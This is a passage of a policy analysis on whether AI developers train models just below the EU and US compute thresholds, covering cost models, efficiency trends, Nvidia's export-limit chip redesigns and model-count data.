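Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments, and assumed an H100 chip rented for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Even at that price, the hypothetical run of 10,000 H100s for 29 days, which stops just below 10^25 operations, would cost about $12.5 million.

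Real projects can cost much more. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and the model used about 2 × 10^25 operations. If all of that spending were proportional to compute, a model at 10^25 operations would have cost more than $50 million. The illustrative $20 million lies between these estimates.

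Good public figures for compliance costs are lacking, so the values of K here are invented. They should differ between laws. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a model costs a company little more than some paperwork. The EU's upper tier also requires testing, risk reduction and protection against theft, which could cost far more. This table gives the largest preferred run, as a multiple of the threshold, for which stopping short would pay:

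| Cost of a run at the threshold | K = $0.2 million | K = $2 million | K = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million (Heim and Koessler, 10^25) | 1.25 | 1.85 | 4.2 |
| $20 million (illustrative) | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.7 |
| $70 million (Heim and Koessler, 10^26) | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.85 |

With the same compliance costs, the American threshold of 10^26 would hold back a narrower range of developers than the EU's 10^25, because those costs would be small compared with the cost of training. If compliance costs stayed the same, the range would widen as training at a given threshold became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

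### What the model predicts

If the model is roughly right, compute totals should cluster at or just below a threshold, with a gap above it. Developers that want far more compute would ignore the threshold and pay to comply. Larger duties should widen the gap and bring more developers into the cluster.

The number of models affected might be modest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 of them will exceed 10^26, which leaves 84 in between. If these are the models that developers would build without any rule, and they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 14 would fall between 1 and 1.48 times the lower threshold, where a developer facing the illustrative costs would stop short.

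The effect would also be brief for a fast-growing developer. If its preferred training run grows fourfold a year, the recent rate for the largest models, the run will go from the threshold to 1.48 times the threshold in less than three and a half months. The rule might delay the developer's first model above the threshold by a few months, or lead it to make one model slightly smaller. A developer with a steady budget could remain in that range for years.

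Under a cap such as the INF Treaty's, K is effectively infinite, so it makes no difference how far past the limit a builder wants to go. A law-abiding army had to keep the range of a ground-launched missile below 500 km whether it wanted 550 km or 1,000 km. Law-abiding builders who want more than the limit should therefore all stop at or below a cap, but only those who want slightly more should stop at or below a trigger.

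### What the model leaves out

K should include only the costs that the law adds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted policies that tie safeguards to their models' capabilities. A company that already tests its models and secures their weights would save less by staying below a threshold. Much of the cost may come with a company's first model above the threshold, when it has to write procedures and hire staff. If so, stopping short with a later model would save little, and bunching should be most common among developers that have never crossed the threshold.

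Some customers may prefer a model that has been through the required tests, especially customers in regulated industries. Crossing the threshold could also help a developer's reputation by marking its model as one of the most advanced. If these benefits exceeded the cost of compliance, K would be negative and a developer might aim just above the threshold, much as carmakers aimed for the next whole number on the fuel-economy label. But a reputation for posing systemic risk might put customers off and add to the cost of crossing.

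Developers also cannot hit a compute total exactly. Heim and Koessler point out that developers plan large runs carefully because so much money is at stake, but a run may still need more data or training than expected. A cautious developer would leave a margin, so the cluster of training runs would probably spread over a range below the threshold instead of forming a sharp peak.

Finally, the model assumes that a developer cannot replace training compute with anything else. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might become as powerful as those above it if it used more compute to answer each question. This would weaken Heim and Koessler's reply, but only if the extra compute helped smaller models more than larger ones. If a new method made every training operation twice as effective, for example, the value of a run would become A·ln(2C),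 which equals A·ln(C) + A·ln(2). The added A·ln(2) is the same whether the developer stops below the threshold or crosses it, so the decision does not change.

Heim and Koessler note that some improvements made after pre-training work better on larger models, so a developer that stopped short of the threshold would also gain less from them. Using extra compute for each answer could make up some of the difference, but the developer would have to pay for it every time someone used the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that companies may hesitate to do this on a large scale but find it worthwhile for models with fewer users, or for customers willing to pay more. A developer with a small, well-paying market would therefore have more reason to stay below the threshold this way than one serving hundreds of millions of people.

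## Why models below a fixed threshold keep getting more capable

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model trained with about as much compute as its 2020 model GPT-3. It scores substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, makes this comparison and estimates from it that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

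The AI laws count the operations a developer performs, but what those operations achieve depends on the methods and data of the time. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some earlier date. If new methods reach the same capability with a third of the compute, a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its legal total is still below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

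### Better algorithms and data

Better algorithms, meaning changes to a model's design or training procedure, make each operation reduce the model's error more. Better data has a similar effect, because a model learns as much from fewer tokens when the developer filters out junk and picks text suited to the intended tasks.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from newer data and newer model designs. They trained small models on different combinations of published designs and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a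 year.

Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and the result may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. They also think that new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

Other experiments suggest that some improvements help more as runs get bigger. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from those years on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and could account for a gain of less than 10 times. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another 10 times. Much of the rest appeared only with scale. The transformer, the design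 behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. Extending that line to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

If this is right, a developer's models will improve more slowly at fixed compute than the usual estimates suggest, because part of the measured progress came from using more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rose each year at a fixed training budget. Its estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's own scale, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

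A developer that stayed small would still have access to new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them even under a cap of eight H100 chips.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a smaller "student" model trains to reproduce those probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next in the original text, so the student learns more from each operation.

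DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from a larger teacher, kept 97 percent of the teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher, as Epoch AI noted in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff. Only a developer who already has the teacher uses this little compute; other developers have to train both models. DistilBERT is also tiny by current standards, so the figure is a poor guide to how much compute distillation saves near 10^25 FLOP. Meta used the method at a much larger scale when it distilled the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a bigger model, Behemoth.

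A student can also learn from text written by a stronger model. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. With either method, the capability of models below a threshold depends partly on models above it. When a stronger teacher appears, the next student can improve without using more compute of its own.

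### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a finished base model, using problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 training steps. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

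Epoch AI argues that results like this weaken training compute as a measure of capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model. A single total for pretraining and later training counts every operation equally. But reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to work through a problem in steps, adds far more capability per operation than pretraining does.

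The article's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had further reasoning training and spent longer on each answer. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thought that the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference. It had to guess the compute figures and whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. Part of the gain also came from the extra time spent on each answer, so the example overstates what training alone achieved.

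The argument still holds for two models with the same legal total. One developer could spend 9.9 × 10^24 operations entirely on pretraining. Another could spend 8.25 × 10^24 on pretraining and a fifth as much, 1.65 × 10^24, on reinforcement learning. The EU would count 9.9 × 10^24 operations for each model, but the second would probably be much better at mathematics and programming.

Scaling up reasoning training can improve a model only so far when total compute is fixed. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed that for pretraining. If reasoning training starts at a few percent of the total, a developer can easily fit in one tenfold increase, but a second would have to take compute from pretraining.

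### More computation when the model is used

A trained model can also use more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or by producing several answers and choosing among them. This does not add to its training compute, and neither do the tools that developers build around it. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that lets Anthropic's Claude models use outside programs and databases and makes them far more useful for programming.

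It is hard to measure separately how much the extra computation helps. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.06, and o3-pro, a version that works longer on each answer, scores 147.51. GPT-5 scores 150.00 and GPT-5 Pro scores 150.29. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. But the standard versions already reason at length, so these comparisons show only the effect of reasoning even longer.

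The shift to models that reason before answering seems to have mattered much more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the index's growth rate to April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that larger-scale reinforcement learning and more computation per answer came in over the same few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. On one test that allows only five attempts and no tools, progress did not speed up.

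### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published unusually detailed evidence on one part of this trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction.

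The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. By Raschka's formula, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second. According to an AI-written news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

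It is unclear from the record how much of this would help a developer below a threshold. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. The steep fall could come from better methods, larger runs or both, and a developer whose compute is fixed can use only the better methods. The LessWrong user gw thinks both contributed (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and began a series of larger runs. The measurement may also be inaccurate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The blogger doubts that this explains the pattern.

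The flat part of the curve is better evidence for Epoch AI's argument. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Epoch AI's own table lists o3 at 147, so the gap is nearly as large. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss cannot measure.

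In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

Ivanov was testing a proposal by Pachocki that resembles a compute threshold. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits on measures such as loss, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov calculates that a limit on loss alone would at most halve the pace of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. Lorica reports a related warning from Anthropic that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning.

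### A run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, one and two years later

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. After t months, a new run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would match a run using the original methods and

9.9 × 10^24 × 2^(t/h) FLOP.

The author of Epoch AI's article on software progress guesses that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. An older and widely used estimate is a halving every eight months. These give:

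| Yearly fall in compute needed | h | Matches after one year | Matches after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2.8 times (older estimate) | 8 months | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 9.9 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^26 |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^28 |

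After anywhere from seven months to more than three years, a model trained just below the EU's threshold would therefore match one trained with the original methods at the American threshold of 10^26.

Published estimates of the growth rate, including their error margins, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year because the evidence is poor. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and most estimates leave out much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Several also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's author made that assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it clearly false. A critic has argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

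The slower estimates are less solid than they look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that give halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured how quickly the price of running models fell, rather than the compute needed to train them.

At the fast end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to match the capability of earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models from 2023 to 2025. The analysis included training after pretraining. A developer below a threshold is in a similar position to these later models' developers, since it can copy published methods and learn from stronger models. But the result rests on trend lines fitted to small numbers of models. The paper's author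 expected compute needs to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

### Efficiency that no rule caused

Developers would pursue all these techniques even if no law mentioned compute, because training is expensive and smaller models cost less to run for each user. Chinese companies have another reason: American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Heim and Koessler describe rising efficiency as "an incremental progression of techniques rather than an active circumvention".

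A company might release a distilled model with a reported total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP because it wanted a cheap product or because it wanted to avoid the EU's upper tier. The compute, method and benchmark scores could be identical in both cases. To tell the two motives apart, an outsider would need the company's planning documents or good evidence of what it would have built without the rule.

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the years when the United States and the EU were adopting compute thresholds. According to gw, OpenAI tried to scale up and failed, but a suspicious observer could easily have mistaken this for deliberate restraint.

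A large group of models would be more informative than any single one. Efficiency gains lower the compute needed at every level of capability, so they give developers no particular reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7 or 12 × 10^24.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

The companies with the largest training runs use the same efficient methods as everyone else, but with more compute. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, the compute gap between them and a developer that stays at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP will grow 16-fold in two years, even if that developer adopts every improvement. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. It adds that auditors can check training compute after a run, and that the figures are comparable between companies.

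A fixed threshold can still cover the most capable models of the day, but it is less reliable for finding every model above a given level of danger, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

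Epoch AI thinks regularly updating the threshold would be enough if only pretraining efficiency were changing. Because reinforcement learning, distillation and tools now matter as well, it suggests combining compute thresholds with tests of the models, or regulating whole companies or particular uses of AI.

Decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run across several data centres, could make the total number of operations harder for outsiders to check. The total itself doesn't change, so a law based on it still applies. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, discussed proposals to make data centres identify customers who used enough compute to train a very large model. Each data centre would see only its own share of a divided run. The article expressed little concern that leading American companies would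 hide their runs this way, and left open whether training would work across data centres with different owners. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, and the speed of light limits how quickly they can do so.

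## Evidence that AI products have been designed to fit under a limit

A compute total just below a threshold does not show why the developer stopped there. It is easier to tell whether a chip was designed to fit under a limit than whether a model was, because chip manufacturers publish specifications and sell the unrestricted versions in other countries. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use for training, has repeatedly redesigned its chips for China to meet US export limits, and said so publicly the first time.

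### The A800 and H800

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule issued on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached two limits at once. The first was a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory. This rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

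The second limit was a processing score of 4,800, which the manufacturer calculated by multiplying the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it was processing. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored 4,800. The Bureau planned to refuse most licence applications, so the rule worked almost like a cap for chipmakers.

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, only 4 percent above the processing limit, and its links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could have escaped the rule by reducing either figure slightly. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second in a new chip, the A800. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* quotes a spokesperson, who said the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to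 exceed it. The spokesperson mentioned programming because the rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to reach the limit.

Nvidia then did the same with the H100, its next and much faster chip. According to the technology news site Fudzilla, a source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the Chinese version, the H800, had about half the H100's link speed.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed (limit 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
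|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | No |

The H800 could be sold without a licence even though its processing score was more than three times the rule's limit, because a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both processing and link speed. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), chipmakers cut link speed but not peak performance so that their products fell just outside the rule. The A800's margin below the link speed limit was probably smaller than the apparent 200 gigabytes per second, since the rule added up the speeds of all of a chip's connections except those to ordinary memory.

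### The H20 and its two siblings

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it rewrote the limits. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out, it dropped the test of link speed, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) instead combined the processing score with "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau's stated reason was "to prevent technical workarounds". Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together.

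Under the new rule, a data-centre chip was restricted if it met any of these descriptions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia soon had three more chips ready for China. These are the figures in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*:

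| Chip | Processing score | Performance density | Nearest limit | Extra performance that would have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 | 1.4 percent |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2 percent |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 | 3.6 percent |

Three Nvidia chips were each within 4 percent of a different limit, which is hard to attribute to chance. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

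The H20 used the same silicon design as the H100 but had about 15 percent of its processing score. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal when running a trained model, so the H20's memory could still deliver 4 terabytes a second. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the three chips, presumably the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

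The 2023 rule also had a lower tier that worked more like a trigger. For chips with a score below 4,800 and a density below 5.92, an exporter could notify the Bureau in advance and wait 25 days for a reply. Nvidia could have offered nearly twice the performance from the H20's silicon under this procedure, but it kept the chip below the notice threshold too. Because the Bureau could have blocked the sale after receiving notice, this choice does not show that a company would redesign a product merely to avoid paperwork.

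In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) had already described the new rule as a warning to chip designers that "The rules will catch up." The rules took about a year to cover the A800 and well over a year to cover the H20.

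On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed close to the earlier export limit. According to a company statement in 3DTested's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had to give up $15 billion in sales, The Express Tribune reported.

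### Limits drawn around existing chips

The evidence is weaker for the RTX 6000D, Nvidia's next chip for China. Notebookcheck, citing Reuters, put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 gigabytes per second, about 0.1 percent below what it gave as the April 2025 limit, 1,400 gigabytes per second. But the investment bank Jefferies put the limit at 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second, and another firm expected the chip to reach about 1.7. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had published no formal specifications. Both accounts have Nvidia aiming just below the limit, but they disagree about what it was.

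A product can also end up just below a limit because officials set the limit above it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau (2026) named two chips already on the market as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X scores 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, 1 percent below the limit. AMD cannot have designed it to fit a rule that did not yet exist. Nvidia, however, made the A800 and the H20 specifically for China after the limits they fit under had been set.

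By late 2026, meeting the American limits no longer guaranteed a sale in China. The United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

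A day earlier the Commerce Department had acted against the renting of restricted chips abroad, which let Chinese companies get round the limits without any redesign. Exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve these companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days.

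### Where known models lie

Developers seldom publish a training compute total, so most counts of models depend on estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* combines Epoch AI's estimates of past models with a forecast. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals:

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
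| End of 2025 (forecast) | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models above the EU threshold grew sixfold in 2024, the year after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Act's duties did not yet apply, but developers knew they were coming. The threshold did not keep the leading companies below it, though it may still have influenced a developer that wanted to use only slightly more compute than the threshold.

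The same database had few models close to the threshold, with only 15 between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one on average would have fallen between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. Two or three models there would have looked like a cluster but could easily have occurred by chance.

Developers probably committed to the first training runs above 10^26 FLOP while Executive Order 14110, which imposed a reporting duty above that figure, was still in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Epoch AI's data show no model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024 and two by April 2025. That timing could suggest that developers waited for the revocation, but a company has to secure chips and prepare data long before a run of that size. The largest known model of 2024, GPT-4o, was also not close to the threshold, having used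 an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well under half of it.

A limited budget is a simpler explanation than deliberate design for a model trained with slightly less compute than a legal threshold. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Clark, estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million, including an allowance for failures, and that very few American companies had spent that much on one run. It put a run of 10^25 at about $10 million, and many companies had spent more than that, including, Clark guessed, the French developer Mistral. A company with $8 million to spend would have stopped a little below the EU's threshold of 10^25 even if the EU had never set one.

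### Looking for a change after August 2025

The forecast can be used as a crude test of whether the EU's duties have had an effect. It is based on trends in models released between 2017 and 2023, before any of these compute thresholds applied, so it roughly estimates how many models developers would have built without them. If far fewer models than forecast exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the EU's rule might be one reason.

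But the forecast's range is too wide to reveal a modest effect. If developers would have built 77 such models by the end of 2026 without the rule, and the rule held back 14, the remaining 63 would still fall within the range of 51 to 119. A slowdown in spending or a shortage of chips could also cause a shortfall.

The start date does not cleanly separate models affected by the rules from unaffected ones either. Developers had known the figure for more than a year and could have adjusted their plans before August 2025. Others had a reason to release models early, because the duties might not apply to models already on the market. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the rules could also make developers less willing to release large models at all. A company could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and avoid the duties by keeping it out of Europe, and training compute figures would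 not show this.

### Chinese open models

Several Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and training token counts, so outsiders can estimate the compute themselves. The formula of six operations per active parameter per token gives these totals for three prominent models released before the EU's duties applied:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute |
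|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

All three are below the EU threshold, but a developer designing to the threshold could have used two or three times as much compute and stayed under it. Counting later training doesn't close the gap, since adding a fifth to DeepSeek-V3's total, roughly the compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, gives about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

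Export controls and model architecture are better explanations. The controls limited these companies' supply of chips, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, a chip Nvidia had made to fit under the 2022 rule. All three models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which takes less compute to train and run. The chip limits may therefore have constrained the training of these models more than the compute threshold did.

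Chip supply is a weaker explanation for newer models. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to AsiaOne. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could reach the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, but would need nearly ten months to reach the American figure of 10^26. A lack of chips would therefore be a less convincing reason for a large Chinese company to stay just below the EU's figure today, though it might still keep one below the American figure.

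Western companies also make models of this size for ordinary commercial reasons. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, the 70-billion-parameter version used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the 405-billion-parameter version nearly 4 × 10^25. Meta crossed the threshold with the larger model on the same day it released the smaller one, so the smaller model's size does not suggest that Meta was avoiding the threshold. The smaller model served customers who could not afford to run the larger one.

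### What a developer would have to admit

Nvidia's statement about the A800 is direct evidence because the company identified the government's test and said the chip met it. The equivalent for a model would be a developer saying that it had chosen how much to train the model, postponed its release or withheld it because of a compute threshold.

Developers have less reason than Nvidia to make such a statement. Nvidia's customers needed to know that they could legally buy the A800, so the company's assurance helped sell the chip. A developer that announced it had stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU's upper tier would gain nothing with customers and might prompt the European Commission to designate the model anyway.

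By default, the Commission's records will contain little evidence that models were designed to stay under the threshold, because the notifications it receives omit models below it. If the AI Office asked the provider of such a model for its compute total, an accurate answer would show only that the provider had complied with the law, unless the Office also obtained documents about why training stopped there.

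### Why current estimates would miss a cluster

Even a sizeable response could be hidden in the available data, although exact compute totals would make it obvious. In the earlier example with $2 million of compliance costs, about 14 developers wanted runs between 1 and 1.48 times the EU threshold and would have done better to stop below it. Suppose all 14 stopped between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and that models were otherwise as common just below the threshold as just above it. There would then be about 18 models in that band instead of the expected 4, and none between 1 and 1.48 times the threshold instead of the expected 14.

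If each estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, the data would show about 27 models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and about 25 between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Without the rule, there would have been about 25 in each range, and chance alone often produces a difference of two models.

Epoch AI's totals also don't match the legal definition, because they leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, even where the EU counts it. If generating that data added a quarter to a model's compute, as it did for phi-4, a model that Epoch AI put at 8.5 × 10^24 would have a legal total of about 1.06 × 10^25. The model would seem to have been designed to stay under the threshold when it was actually above it.

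Epoch AI's database of notable models is also biased toward large models. It includes models that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically significant or the best at some task. Models near the largest of their day nearly always qualify, but researchers are more likely to overlook smaller ones. As the largest training runs grow, 10^25 FLOP is further below them, so a database of notable models becomes less suitable for studying the EU threshold.

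### Data that would settle the question

A good test would start with the compute totals of every general-purpose model between roughly 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, all counted by the European Commission's method. Developers could give these totals confidentially to the AI Office or an independent auditor, who would publish only the number of models in each narrow range of compute. The auditor should also recalculate each total from records of the chips and hours used in training. If the reported totals clustered below the threshold and the recalculated ones did not, developers would be choosing favourable ways of counting rather than training smaller models.

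Engineers often plan experiments in powers of ten, so some runs might cluster around 10^25 even without a law. Researchers could check whether runs also cluster around 10^24, where no legal duty begins. They could also look at models offered only in China, which the EU's rules don't cover. A shortage just above 10^25 among models sold in Europe, but not among the China-only models, would be much stronger evidence of designing to the limit than a cluster alone.

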